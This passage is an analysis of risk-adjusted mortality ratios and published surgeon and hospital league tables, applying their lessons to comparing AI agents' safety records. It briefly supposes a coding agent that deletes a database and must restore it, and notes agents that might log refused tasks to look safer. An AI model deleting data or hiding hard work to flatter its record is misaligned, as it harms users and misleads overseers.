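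Campbell and colleagues built England's summary hospital mortality index this way. They fitted a separate regression for each of 138 groups of diagnoses, using age, sex, whether the admission was planned, and a score for the patient's other illnesses. The expected death rates from these models accounted for 81% of the variation in hospitals' crude death rates. Poverty in the patient's area and earlier emergency admissions also predicted death, but adding them changed no hospital's index by more than 5%, so the index omits them. Similarly, a feature that strongly predicts failure can be unnecessary for comparing agents if they all encounter it about equally often.

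It is harder to say what makes a task difficult for an AI agent. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, sorts its tasks into difficulty bands. When agents reviewed treatment requests for an insurer, they succeeded on 28.1% of attempts at easy tasks and 5.9% at hard ones. When they prepared requests for an insurer's approval, the figures were 15.6% and 12.2%, so the bands hardly predicted failure on those tasks. Simple measures of difficulty, such as the size of the correct solution, can also mislead. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identified 12 coding tasks that no agent solved, although each correct solution required at most ten changes to a single file.

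*DARE* (2026) measures a repair task's difficulty by the share of agents that failed on it. The difficulty ranking of tasks changed little as agents improved, with a correlation of 0.92 between earlier and later submissions, but the failure rates depended on which agents had tried the tasks. This measure suits tests where many agents attempt the same task. Customers rarely give one task to several agents, so field records would need a model that predicts difficulty from the task's features.

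Adjusting for difficulty can also make unsafe agents look somewhat safer than they are. If the least safe agents do most of the hard work, their failures raise the group's failure rate on hard tasks, and the adjustment attributes some of those failures to the tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* separates the effect of the agent from the effect of the task by comparing different tasks done by the same agent and different agents on the same task. A regression with a term for each agent can make both comparisons at once if enough agents have done both easy and hard work.

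### Why two ratios may not be comparable

Suppose agents H and J would both fail on 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. H does only easy tasks, where the average agent fails 1% of the time, so the ratio of its failure rate to the average is 2.0. J does only hard tasks, where the average is 10%, so its ratio is 1.0. Ranking by this ratio would put J well above H, although a buyer who gave them the same task would face the same risk with either.

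This happens because an observed-to-expected ratio averages the agent's failure rate relative to the group's across kinds of task, weighting each kind by the failures expected from that agent's own work. H and J both fail twice as often as average on easy tasks and at the average rate on hard ones, but H's ratio puts all the weight on easy tasks and J's puts it all on hard ones. The problem would disappear if each agent's relative failure rate were the same on every kind of task.

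Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, give an example in which two hospitals with the same death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients have ratios of 61 and 136 (hospital ratios are usually multiplied by 100). They then tested how much the mix of patients mattered among 61 Dutch hospitals. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed the ratios by less than one point on average, and none crossed the 95% funnel limits. Giving every hospital the average distribution of other illnesses, however, moved eight hospitals across a limit and raised one hospital's ratio from 95 to 123, which moved it from 23rd place to 57th.

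The effect of urgency was small partly because the hospitals admitted similar shares of urgent patients, ranging from 60% to 68% at the middle half of the hospitals. The difficulty of AI agents' work could vary far more, since one agent may only answer questions about opening hours while another negotiates contracts.

### Direct standardisation and overlap

Direct standardisation avoids the problem by applying every agent's failure rates to the same mix of tasks. F and G together did 1,100 easy tasks and 900 hard ones, so the mix is 55% easy and 45% hard. On that mix, F would fail 0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 10%, or 5.1% of the time, and G would fail 3.9% of the time.

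A buyer can weight each agent's failure rates by the mix of tasks it expects to have. The mix can change the ranking when agents have different strengths. If agent K fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and agent L fails on 1.5% and 8%, K is safer if fewer than one eighth of the buyer's tasks are hard, and L is safer if more are. Goldstein describes a similar result in English primary schools, which could rank very differently for pupils who started with low attainment than for those who started with high attainment.

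The method needs a reliable failure rate for each agent on every kind of task. With those rates, it would correctly give H and J the same score, but neither score can be calculated because H has no record on hard tasks and J has none on easy ones. F's score can be calculated, but it is sensitive to single failures on hard tasks. One more failure among F's 100 hard tasks would raise its standardised rate by 0.45 percentage points, but its raw rate by only 0.1 points.

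Leaving out the missing categories can reverse a comparison. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals, one of which admits no children and has death rates 20% higher than the other's for adults and for elderly patients. If the analyst omits the children, the worse hospital gets a standardised rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions, against 15 for the better one. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 raises the worse hospital's rate to 16. This still understates the difference, because the better hospital's rate includes children, who have a high death rate in this example. The full 20% difference appears only when the comparison is restricted to adults and elderly patients.

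Gaps like these are normal in detailed data. Nicholl and colleagues examined about six million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a regression model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. They proposed using the model to predict each patient's risk, sorting patients into about ten bands of similar risk, and standardising directly across the bands. Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary direct standardisation were outside the worst 40 under the new method. Its results were very close to those of the ordinary observed-to-expected ratio, which suggests the ratios were fairly comparable between hospitals in that data.

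Risk bands would help compare agents that do many different tasks, but not agents with short records. An agent with ten interactions might have one in each band, so its failure rate in every band would be either 0% or 100%. For such agents, indirect standardisation is usually the only practical choice, and the publisher should compare only agents that do similar work. Pouw and colleagues similarly suggest separate groups for small regional hospitals and large teaching hospitals.

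No formula can adjust for difficulty when agents' tasks don't overlap at all. If only one agent does a certain kind of task, the group's failure rate on that task is the agent's own rate, so its ratio of observed to expected failures will be 1 however dangerous it is. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires crash and mileage data from similar roads.

### What to record and what to leave unadjusted

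To adjust agents' failure rates for difficulty, a record would have to include the type of task, the agent's permissions, its autonomy (how much it does before anyone checks), the human supervision it receives, and whether users were hostile. But some of these are choices that affect safety, and adjusting for them can hide their effects.

*Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) uses surgery to illustrate the problem. The operation a patient had is useful for estimating risk, but the choice of operation partly reflects the surgeon's judgement, which is part of the quality of care. A repeat operation is riskier than a first one, but if it was needed because the first went badly, adjusting for the added risk would excuse the original mistake. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a database and then has to restore it shouldn't get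 credit for taking on a difficult repair.

What to adjust for depends on the comparison. A regulator judging an operator wants to hold it responsible for its choices. A buyer who has already decided on a set-up wants to compare models under that set-up.

| What to record | Who usually decides it | Adjust when judging an operator? | Adjust when choosing a model for a fixed set-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
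| Type of task | Customer | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile users | People outside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | Operator | No, unless the task requires them | Yes |
| Autonomy | Operator | No | Yes |
| Human supervision | Operator | No | Yes |
| Steps taken, tools used and retries | Agent | No | No |

Suppose most help-desk agents only draft refunds and harm customers in 1% of cases. One operator lets its agent pay refunds directly, and that agent harms customers in 4% of cases. If 4% is typical of agents with permission to pay, adjusting for permissions gives the operator a ratio of observed to expected harm of 1.0. Without the adjustment, the ratio is about 4, which is the right figure for a regulator if drafting refunds would have been enough.

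Supervision is especially hard to adjust for because it affects both how many failures occur and how likely someone is to notice them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that Copilot's proposals received an average of 4.94 reviews each and Codex's 1.39, while projects accepted 68.0% of Copilot's proposals and 77.9% of Codex's. The data cannot show whether Copilot's work was worse, its tasks were harder or its reviewers were stricter.

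The record also needs a consistent definition of a task. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* examines whether an admission means the same thing at one hospital as at another. An agent that logs each step of a job as a separate task will have more exposure than one that logs the whole job once. Tasks that an agent refuses or passes to a person should stay in the log so that readers can see whether the agent kept only the easy ones.

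### When adjustment makes a comparison worse

Adjustment assumes that a recorded feature means the same thing for every agent or hospital. Assuming this when it is false is called the constant risk fallacy. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with two imaginary hospitals that have the same patients, the same quality of care and 1,500 deaths each. One records its patients' other illnesses correctly, so its expected deaths are 1,500 and its mortality ratio is 100. The other records too few of them, which makes its patients look healthier than they are, so its expected deaths fall to 743 and its ratio rises to 202. Adjustment therefore makes the second hospital look twice as dangerous as the first, although the unadjusted comparison correctly showed them as equal.

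The same thing could happen with difficulty labels. Suppose two operators run identical agents on 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and each has 55 failures. If one operator labels half of its hard tasks as easy, its expected failures drop from 55 to 32.5 and its ratio rises to 1.7. If the other labels every task as hard, its ratio falls to 0.55. Operators would therefore have a reason to overstate difficulty. Some hospitals changed how they recorded risk factors after their ratios became public.

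Mohammed and colleagues looked for the problem in real data from four hospitals in the English West Midlands. The hospitals' published ratios came from the Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London, and ranged from 88 to 143. If a risk factor means the same thing everywhere, its relation to death should not vary much between hospitals after adjustment. This held for sex and poverty, and the relation for age varied only slightly.

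The score for other illnesses did not pass. Each extra point raised the odds of death by up to 7% more than the national model allowed in one hospital, and by 8% less in another. These differences faded as all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that the differences came from record-keeping. Emergency admission did worse, with an effect on the odds of death that exceeded the model's allowance by between 38% and 355%. The hospitals also had different admission practices. Between 10% and 20% of their emergency patients went home or died on the day they arrived, and these patients had less than half the death rate of those who stayed longer.

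But the relation may also vary because a hospital treats one group of patients badly, as Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge. In that case the adjustment is not at fault and the higher ratio is correct. The 355% figure came from Mid Staffordshire. The national regulator later found that poor emergency care there had led to unnecessary deaths, so at least part of the apparent bias may have been a real failure of care.

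Their simplest safeguard is to ask whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A patient's age would not change, but the number of recorded illnesses might. For AI agents, the wording of a customer's request would stay the same under a different operator, but a difficulty score assigned by the operator might not. An independent assessor could score a sample of each operator's tasks without knowing which agent did them.

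### Different methods, different hospitals

Analysts can adjust the same data differently and reach different verdicts. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that Massachusetts ran before deciding whether to publish hospital-wide death rates. The state gave four commercial vendors the same data on 2,528,624 discharges from its hospitals. Each vendor used its own method to calculate every patient's risk of death and every hospital's expected deaths.

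The vendors' predictions for the same patients had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.70. In 2006, 12 of the 28 hospitals with higher-than-expected mortality by one method had lower-than-expected mortality by at least one of the others, so a hospital's rating could have depended on which company the state had hired.

The vendors also analysed different sets of patients. Their inclusion rules kept between 28% and 95% of discharges, and the death rates in two vendors' samples were 4.0% and 5.9%, compared with a state average of 2.1%. Other studies suggest that choices like these matter more than the statistical method. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* applied several statistical methods to the same Norwegian patients, and they agreed on which hospitals were outliers in 48 of 51 cases for heart attack and 50 of 51 for stroke. In *Comparing hospital mortality*,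 also from Norway, changing which deaths counted and which hospital they counted against reduced the correlation between hospitals' ranks for hip fracture to as little as 0.49.

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* separated the two sources of error more directly. It compared hospitals' adjusted death rates based on billing codes with rates based on a careful reading of patients' charts. When the charts determined who had sepsis and the codes supplied only the risk factors, the correlation was 0.91, even though the codes missed many risk factors. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the codes also determined who had sepsis.

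Anyone comparing AI agents should settle which tasks and failures count before worrying about the regression. The publisher should also choose the method in advance or report the results under several. Otherwise an operator could try several adjustments and publish the most flattering. *What is the empirical evidence …?* (Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford, 2007), a review of whether hospitals with high adjusted death rates give worse care, cites one writer's suggestion that canny hospitals might do this.

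### The defenders' reply

The Dr Foster researchers accepted that poor recording affects the ratios but disputed how much. In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), Aylin, Bottle and Jarman called the example of the two imaginary hospitals extreme and noted that its data were artificial. Removing the adjustment for other illnesses changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of English hospital trusts, according to a result cited in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*. Jarman, who developed the ratios, wrote in a comment on Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* that high ratios stayed high and low ones stayed low without this adjustment, though some hospitals would move just across a funnel limit.

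The figures in the article he was replying to are less reassuring. On a chart from the Dr Foster Unit itself, hospitals that recorded about 2.5 diagnoses per patient had ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those that recorded 5.5 to 6. Some of that gap could be real, because the chart doesn't show whether hospitals with few recorded diagnoses keep poor records or have healthier patients. But a gap that large is enough to change many ranks.

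The defenders' stronger argument is that the ratios are a screening tool. Bottle and colleagues describe using them alongside other measures and following up by checking the data and reading patients' notes. *Some background to this article* (2011) calls the difference between a ratio of 118 and one of 122 "immaterial" for that purpose, because either would prompt a closer look. This argument supports using a ratio to choose which hospitals to inspect, but not to rank them in a league table, where a four-point difference can span many hospitals. It also assumes that the ratio is on the right side of 100, which was not a safe assumption in Massachusetts. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 English trusts were outside the 99.8% funnel limits in 2008–2009, and that the plot could not show how much of this excess variation came from differences in care.

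Mid Staffordshire is their main example of a useful warning. The regulator had rated the trust fair to good, based largely on the trust's self-assessment. When Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for 2005–2006, the trust put much of its effort into finding out whether poor recording was to blame. The regulator investigated in 2008 and found poor emergency care. An operator whose agent has a high ratio may also be right that the difficulty labels are wrong, but checking the labels is no reason to delay examining the failures.

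## Disputes over published tables of surgeons and hospitals

Surgeons' records are closer than hospitals' to the length of most AI agents' records. Public tables that name surgeons have also existed long enough for critics to test them and publishers to reply.

### Named surgeons in England

In June 2013 the NHS in England published death rates for individual surgeons for the first time. Supporters called it a major breakthrough in transparency that could help raise standards. In *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, Walker, Neuburger and colleagues (2013) used national hospital records to estimate how many operations each surgeon did, and warned that these numbers were low enough to create false complacency among patients and surgeons.

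In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) tested this on the published figures. They used national death rates and surgeons' caseloads for six procedures between 2010 and 2014 to calculate the tables' power to detect surgeons with death rates two to five times the average, using an upper 95% control limit. The last column below is the typical caseload multiplied by the national death rate.

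| Procedure | Surgeons | National death rate | Typical operations per surgeon | Expected deaths per surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 742 | 3.0% | 55 | 1.7 |
| Stomach and oesophagus cancer | 195 | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 |
| Planned aortic aneurysm repair | 417 | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 |
| Hip replacement | 1,625 | 0.4% | 48 | 0.2 |
| Weight-loss surgery | 124 | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 |
| Thyroid removal | 175 | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 |

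A colon surgeon with 55 operations (the median) and a 9% death rate (three times the national rate) had only about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit. A 90% chance would require around 200 operations, and the busiest surgeon in the data had done 237. Among hip replacement surgeons with five times the average death rate, fewer than one in five would exceed the limit.

In thyroid surgery, no choice of limit would help much. A surgeon with 69 operations and five times the average death rate has a 76% chance of having no deaths on record. Detecting such a surgeon with 80% power, using the exact binomial limit, would take roughly 1,700 operations, about 25 times the average record. Harrison and colleagues doubt that a thyroid surgeon does enough operations in a career.

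The 20% figure for colon surgery depends heavily on where the limit is. Harrison and colleagues' formula, Wilson's interval placed around the national rate, puts it at seven deaths in 55 operations. But Wilson's interval describes the uncertainty about an underlying rate, not the range of results that an average surgeon should have. An average surgeon would reach seven deaths about once in 800 records, whereas a 95% limit is supposed to allow about one false alarm in 40. The exact limits used for funnel plots give different answers:

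| Limit | Deaths in 55 needed to exceed it | Chance for a surgeon with a 3% rate | Chance for a surgeon with a 9% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% | 5 | 2.4% | 56% |
| Harrison and colleagues' | 7 | 0.1% | 22% |
| Exact 99.8% | 8 | 0.02% | 12% |

The tables could have identified more than half of the colon surgeons with a tripled death rate, but only with limits that also flagged one in 40 average surgeons. The six procedures have about 3,300 surgeon records in total, and exact 95% limits would flag several dozen of those by chance. But the auditors found all but one surgeon acceptable, so they must have used stricter limits or cleared surgeons after a closer look.

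This makes "within the expected range" weak evidence that a surgeon is safe. If the limit is seven deaths, 99.9% of average colon surgeons would get that verdict, but so would 78% of surgeons with three times the average death rate. If one surgeon in 20 has that higher rate, the verdict lowers the probability that a particular surgeon is one of them from 5% to 3.9%.

The verdict also leaves out evidence in the record. No deaths in 55 operations favours a 3% death rate over a 9% rate by more than 30 to 1, and six deaths favours the 9% rate by about as much. Surgeons with either record would be within the range, so a patient who saw only the verdict could not tell them apart. Publishing the number of deaths and operations would have been more useful than the verdict alone.

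Harrison and colleagues advise measuring outcomes that are common and matter to patients. For example, if 20% of colon patients had a certain complication, a surgeon with twice that rate would have an 89% chance of exceeding the exact 95% limit over 55 operations. A surgeon with twice the usual death rate would have a 23% chance. An operator of AI agents could similarly count harmful actions that a human reviewer blocked, but would first have to check that agents with more blocked actions also cause more harm.

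For rare outcomes, they recommend analysing results mainly by hospital. This gives longer records but can hide a surgeon with poor results. If ten colon surgeons at one hospital each do 55 operations, and one has a 9% death rate while the rest have 3%, the hospital's overall rate is 3.6%. The hospital then has only about a 10% chance of exceeding its own 95% limit. Harrison and colleagues suggest that hospitals look for such surgeons through regular appraisal and feedback from co-workers, and follow results continuously instead of waiting for the next table.

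### The suspension at Leeds

Surgeons and hospitals that exceed a limit can face action before anyone has checked the data. In March 2013, three months before the surgeon tables appeared, Leeds General Infirmary suspended children's heart surgery. Preliminary figures from the national audit, based on incomplete data from the hospital, had suggested a death rate about twice the expected one. The NHS's medical director, Bruce Keogh, had also heard concerns about staffing. Supporters of the unit were suspicious of the timing, because a court had quashed a plan to close it only the day before. Operations resumed within two weeks, after a fuller analysis put the unit's deaths within the expected limits.

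This doesn't prove that the suspension was a mistake, because Keogh had to decide before he could know the result. Closing a safe unit does harm, because sick children must travel further or wait. Suppose that leaving a dangerous unit open for two weeks does ten times as much harm. Closing the unit is then the better choice whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. A public accusation required a probability of 80% in the earlier example, where the regulator considered a false accusation four times as bad as a miss.

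Preliminary data can therefore justify a pause long before they justify a bad rating. At Leeds, a children's heart unit could not close quietly, so parents took the pause as a verdict on the unit. Pausing an AI agent will often be easier, since its operator may be able to send the work to another agent or to staff while someone checks the logs. A public register that recorded every such pause as a failure would discourage operators from pausing their agents.

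### ProPublica's Surgeon Scorecard

In July 2015, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published its Surgeon Scorecard, which gave an "adjusted complication rate" for each of about 17,000 named surgeons in up to eight planned procedures, such as hip replacement and gallbladder removal. ProPublica analysed Medicare billing records for 2.3 million operations. It counted deaths as complications, along with returns to hospital within 30 days for problems that a panel of medical experts thought the operation could have caused.

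In September 2015, the research institute RAND published *A Methodological Critique of the ProPublica Surgeon Scorecard*, in which Friedberg, Pronovost and colleagues advised patients not to treat the scores as valid or reliable predictors of a surgeon's results. ProPublica replied in October that the critique was a mixture of opinion and conjecture. Friedberg, Bilimoria and colleagues answered in *Response to ProPublica's Rebuttal of Our Critique of the Surgeon Scorecard*.

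ProPublica and its critics disagreed first about whether the Scorecard's scores measured complications. The critics cited a study in which 67% of complications within 30 days occurred before the patient left hospital, so the Scorecard would mostly miss them. ProPublica objected, reasonably, that the study mostly covered much more complex surgery. In the study's one comparable group, breast operations, 92% of complications came after discharge. The critics then checked seven of the Scorecard's eight procedures in a surgical registry, covering more than 57,000 operations, and found that 88% of complications occurred before discharge. The share was 64% for gallbladder removal and 90% for hip replacement.

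This settles the factual question in the critics' favour, because their second figure comes from the right operations. ProPublica had good reasons to leave out complications during the first stay. Hospitals reported them inconsistently, and ProPublica wanted to count only serious events. But without them the measure is a rate of death and readmission, and the critics suggested that ProPublica could simply rename it.

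The omission can also distort comparisons. Suppose two surgeons both have complications in 5% of patients. One sends patients home early, so half the complications appear after discharge. The other keeps them longer, so only a fifth do. If every later complication leads to a readmission, the first surgeon's score is 2.5% and the second's is 1%, although their patients are equally safe. A table of AI agents would have the same problem if it counted only failures that customers reported after a task was closed, since some agents close tasks sooner than others.

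ProPublica's critics wanted it to check its billing-based scores against detailed records for a representative sample of patients, as others had done for Medicare's hospital death rates. ProPublica argued that no national database of clinical records existed, and that requiring one would rule out national reporting. The critics had not asked for such a database, and ProPublica's rebuttal did not answer their modest request.

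#### Wrong surgeons and harder patients

Some billing records named the wrong person as the surgeon, including doctors in unrelated specialties and people who were not doctors. ProPublica screened for these errors and found them in less than 1% of the operations. It then removed any doctor who worked at a hospital that had misattributed more than 5% of claims for a procedure, or more than 100 claims overall. The critics replied that a cardiologist and a heart surgeon they had already named were still listed as having replaced hips at Massachusetts General Hospital.

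ProPublica's screen could detect a hip replacement credited to a cardiologist but not one credited to the wrong hip surgeon, so the figure of under 1% covers only the errors that are easy to see. This is a more serious problem than the two leftover entries, which matter little among 17,000 surgeons. A single readmission credited to the wrong surgeon matters a good deal in a short record, because it adds two percentage points to the raw rate of someone with 50 operations, when the average rate was about 3%. Estimating how often such errors happened would require comparing a sample of claims with hospitals' own records.

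ProPublica had a better answer on case mix, because it had chosen routine planned operations, excluded emergency admissions, transfers and unusual diagnoses, and adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. Restricting a comparison to similar work is often safer than relying on a statistical model to correct for large differences, and the critics gave ProPublica little credit for doing so. But restriction does not make the remaining patients identical. ProPublica pointed out that 97% of them neither died nor returned to hospital, and that many surgeons with difficult patients had good scores. But the scores depend entirely on the other 3%, and one surgeon's patients could still face twice the risk of another's. Surgeons with difficult patients could also be penalized on average even if many of them scored well. ProPublica could have tested this by checking whether its model predicted the right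 number of readmissions among the sickest patients.

#### Separating the surgeon from the hospital

ProPublica's hierarchical model estimated one effect for each surgeon and another for each hospital. ProPublica set the hospital effect to zero when it calculated surgeons' individual rates, so that working at a weak hospital would not make a good surgeon look worse.

Friedberg and colleagues objected that when a hospital's surgeons do well, a model cannot distinguish the effect of good nursing from the effect of recruiting good surgeons. Suppose one hospital hires excellent surgeons whose patients have a 2% complication rate, another hires poor ones with a 4% rate, and the hospitals are otherwise equal. The model attributes much of the gap to the hospitals. Setting the hospital effects to zero then gives the two groups of surgeons similar scores, and a patient relying on those scores would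 not know that one group has twice the complication rate of the other.

ProPublica replied that its search for surgeons "near me" did include hospital effects, which is a fair correction for patients who used the search. But the individual pages still showed rates without the hospital effect, and local newspapers used them to compare surgeons at different hospitals. The critics were right about the statistics here, and ProPublica was right that judging surgeons fairly and advising patients require different estimates. Patients get the hospital along with the surgeon, so the main estimate should have combined the two effects. Separating them would require data on surgeons who operate at several hospitals.

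#### Wide intervals and coloured bands

Finally, the critics objected that the intervals were wide compared with the differences between surgeons, and that ProPublica had set no minimum reliability and apparently had not calculated reliability at all. As a rough example, if surgeons' underlying rates averaged 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, each surgeon would need about 290 operations for half of the observed variation to reflect real differences. At 100 operations each, about a quarter would.

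ProPublica denied that it could misclassify anyone, saying that it showed each surgeon's rate as a shaded interval against green, yellow and red bands without assigning the surgeon to a band. But the Scorecard put a red exclamation mark beside any hospital that had a surgeon in the high band, which required assigning surgeons to that band. The mark also penalises large hospitals. If each average surgeon has a 10% chance of landing in the high band by luck, a hospital with two such surgeons has a 19% chance of getting the mark, and one with ten has a 65% chance.

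ProPublica made a stronger argument about the opposite error. When two surgeons' intervals overlap but one is more likely than not to be worse, labeling both "as expected" hides information a patient would want. This is correct for a patient who has to choose a surgeon and has no other information. Requiring a minimum reliability is stricter than such a patient needs, but it is reasonable before putting a red mark beside a hospital's name.

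However, the argument works only if the estimate measures the right thing, and nobody had established that the Scorecard's did. ProPublica cited more than 1.8 million views, few complaints from doctors, and surgeons who said the results matched their own records. None of these is a test of whether patients of low-scoring surgeons do better. ProPublica also reported that ordinary people in its user tests understood the intervals. The critics cited earlier research to the contrary and noted that ProPublica had not published the tests. They also pointed to news reports that repeated the scores without the intervals.

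### England's quarterly ranking of hospital trusts

Since September 2025, England has also ranked its NHS trusts every quarter on overall performance rather than safety, with separate tables for acute hospitals, mental health and community services, and ambulances. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets separate scores for measures such as waiting times, finances and staff surveys, and the average runs from 1.00 (best) to 4.00 (worst). NHS England also places each trust in one of four segments, which help determine how much support or intervention it receives. Each table ranks all the trusts in segment 1 above all those in segment 2, and so on, and uses the average score only to order trusts within a segment.

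Under the 2025/26 rules, a trust in financial deficit could not be placed above segment 3, however good its other results. In the third quarter of that year, Royal Berkshire's score of 1.50 was the sixth best of 134 acute trusts, but it was in segment 3 and ranked 28th.

The latest acute table, which NHS England published on 10 September 2026, covers April to June. Comparing it with the NHS England table for the third quarter of 2025/26 shows how loosely ranks follow scores:

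| Trust | Score and rank, third quarter 2025/26 | Score and rank, first quarter 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Victoria Hospital | 1.69, 29th | 1.58, 2nd |
| Royal Berkshire | 1.50, 28th | 1.89, 33rd |
| Frimley Health | 2.20, 45th | 1.81, 9th |
| London North West | 1.85, 16th | 2.43, 71st |

Queen Victoria Hospital gained 27 places when its score improved by 0.11, because it moved from segment 3 to segment 1. Royal Berkshire's score worsened by 0.39, but it lost only five places.

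Trusts in the middle of the table also have similar scores. In the third quarter of 2025/26, scores of 2.47 and 2.51 were nine places apart. The same 0.04 gap covers nine places in the latest table, where trusts scoring 2.37 are joint 60th and those scoring 2.41 are joint 69th. According to Patient Safety Learning, the number of measures for acute trusts has risen from 23 to 35. For a trust with scores on all 35, a difference of 0.04 in the average is 1.4 points in total, which a large change on a single measure could produce. Some of the movement between the two tables may also be due to the new measures rather than performance.

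#### What NHS England's own checks found

NHS England publishes 95% intervals for the scores and ranks. In its explanatory example, one trust in the top segment could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. Unlike the intervals for fertility clinics and surgeons, these reflect how much a trust's results vary from one measure to another, not how few patients it treated. A trust with excellent finances and long waits gets a wide interval even if both results are certain. The interval still indicates how much the rank might depend on which measures NHS England chose.

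NHS England's explanation supports the critics who doubted that general readers would understand the Scorecard's intervals. It says that one trust is at least as good as another because its lowest possible score, "1.7", is lower than the other's highest, "1.5". But 1.7 is not lower than 1.5, and the comparison is also the wrong way round. The scores would show that a trust is better only if its highest plausible score were below the other trust's lowest.

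Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025/26, 48 trusts changed segment for reasons other than the deficit rule. On NHS England's funnel plot of changes in score, only 18 trusts were outside the 95% limits, including three outside the 99.8% limits. With about 200 trusts across the three tables, chance would put around ten outside the 95% limits. NHS England therefore advises readers to judge change by score rather than segment, and warns that some changes come from how trusts report data. However, the tables still rank trusts by segment first. In the same quarter, six acute trusts moved 30 places or more, according to HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table*.

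#### Who a single rank is for

The King's Fund and the Nuffield Trust, two British health think tanks, both doubted that the ranks would help patients. The King's Fund objected that a single rank for a trust hides differences between its departments and between its hospitals. One trust in Manchester, for example, runs ten hospitals. A patient at a highly ranked trust may still wait a long time for an operation at the local hospital. The King's Fund suggested ranking hospitals or departments separately, and thought the dashboard of underlying results might be more useful to the public than the league tables.

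Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) pointed out that the scores leave out many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival, and give finances considerable weight. It added that small or remote trusts may rank low because of old buildings or trouble recruiting staff, which they can do little about.

Ranking departments separately would answer the King's Fund's objection, but each rank would be based on fewer patients and so be less certain. The individual measures avoid part of this problem, because a patient who wants a short wait can look up a trust's waiting times without having them averaged with its finances. Similarly, an overall score for AI agents that combines safety, cost and speed could place a dangerous agent high because it is cheap, and a buyer could not tell this from any interval around the score.

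Ten of the top twelve acute trusts in the latest ranking are specialist trusts, such as heart, cancer and eye hospitals, although only 16 of the 134 trusts ranked are specialist. NHS England warns that comparing them with general hospitals isn't always fair, because they treat different patients and do different work. It labels each trust's type so that readers can compare trusts of the same type, but it still ranks them all in one list.

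The case for publishing trusts' results is stronger than the case for ranking them all in a single order. NHS England wants to find trusts that need help, give the best ones more freedom, and let local authorities hold trusts to account. Critics accept that patients should have good information about performance, and the King's Fund says that league tables can be useful if they are done well. Publication also makes it much easier for outsiders to find faults like the ones above. None of these aims requires telling the public that one trust is 60th and another 69th. Individual results, grouped by type of trust, would serve patients and local authorities better, and NHS England could use persistently poor scores to decide where to intervene.

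In November 2026 the Health Foundation, a charity, published an analysis of the most recent acute results that reached a milder conclusion. According to TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026), the foundation identified five problems and called for simpler and more consistent tables. Consistency would at least show whether a trust had changed or only the measures had. It would not resolve the Nuffield Trust's other concerns, that trusts will concentrate on whatever raises their rank soonest and that patients and staff will avoid the lowest-ranked ones.

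## How surgeons and hospitals changed their behaviour after publication

In December 1990, New York's health department published death rates after heart bypass surgery for every hospital in the state that performed it. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, naming surgeons as well as hospitals. New York's risk-adjusted death rate for the surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Supporters of publication credited it with much of the decline, and researchers have argued about the cause ever since.

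New York's health department had not wanted to name surgeons. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the department's side. The department thought surgeons did too few operations a year for reliable rates, but *Newsday* sued for the figures, won, and published them in December 1991. From 1992 the department combined three years of results and named only surgeons with at least 200 operations at one hospital, which it believed would make the rates stable. But a surgeon with a 3% death rate could easily have anywhere from two to 11 deaths in 200 operations, so a surgeon near the minimum still had good reason to worry about a few difficult patients.

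### Three ways to lower a published death rate

Suppose 1,000 patients a year at one hospital are candidates for heart surgery. Of these, 800 have a 2% risk of dying after the operation, and 200 are frail, with an average risk of 10%. Half of the frail patients have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk. Surgeons can tell which is which by examining them, but the recorded data don't show the difference. At first the hospital operates on everyone, and 36 patients die, which is the expected number. The table compares three things the hospital could do after publication, assuming that a fifth of the frailest patients would die without surgery.

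| Response | Deaths after surgery | Expected deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 36 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Improve care and prevent seven deaths | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 36 | 0.81 | 29 |
| Turn away the 100 frailest patients | 21 of 900 (2.3%) | 26 | 0.81 | 41 |
| Record 100 ordinary patients as frail | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 44 | 0.82 | 36 |

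The published ratio improves by almost the same amount whether surgeons provide better care or turn patients away, although only better care saves lives and turning patients away leads to five more deaths. Adjusting for case mix does not prevent this, because surgeons know things about their patients that are not in the data.

Other figures can help distinguish better care from changes in recording and from turning patients away. If the hospital has only changed its recording, the unadjusted death rate stays the same. If it has turned patients away, its own results improve but deaths among everyone with the disease do not fall. A measure of patients' health that the hospital can't easily alter, such as age, also helps.

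### The argument over New York's 41%

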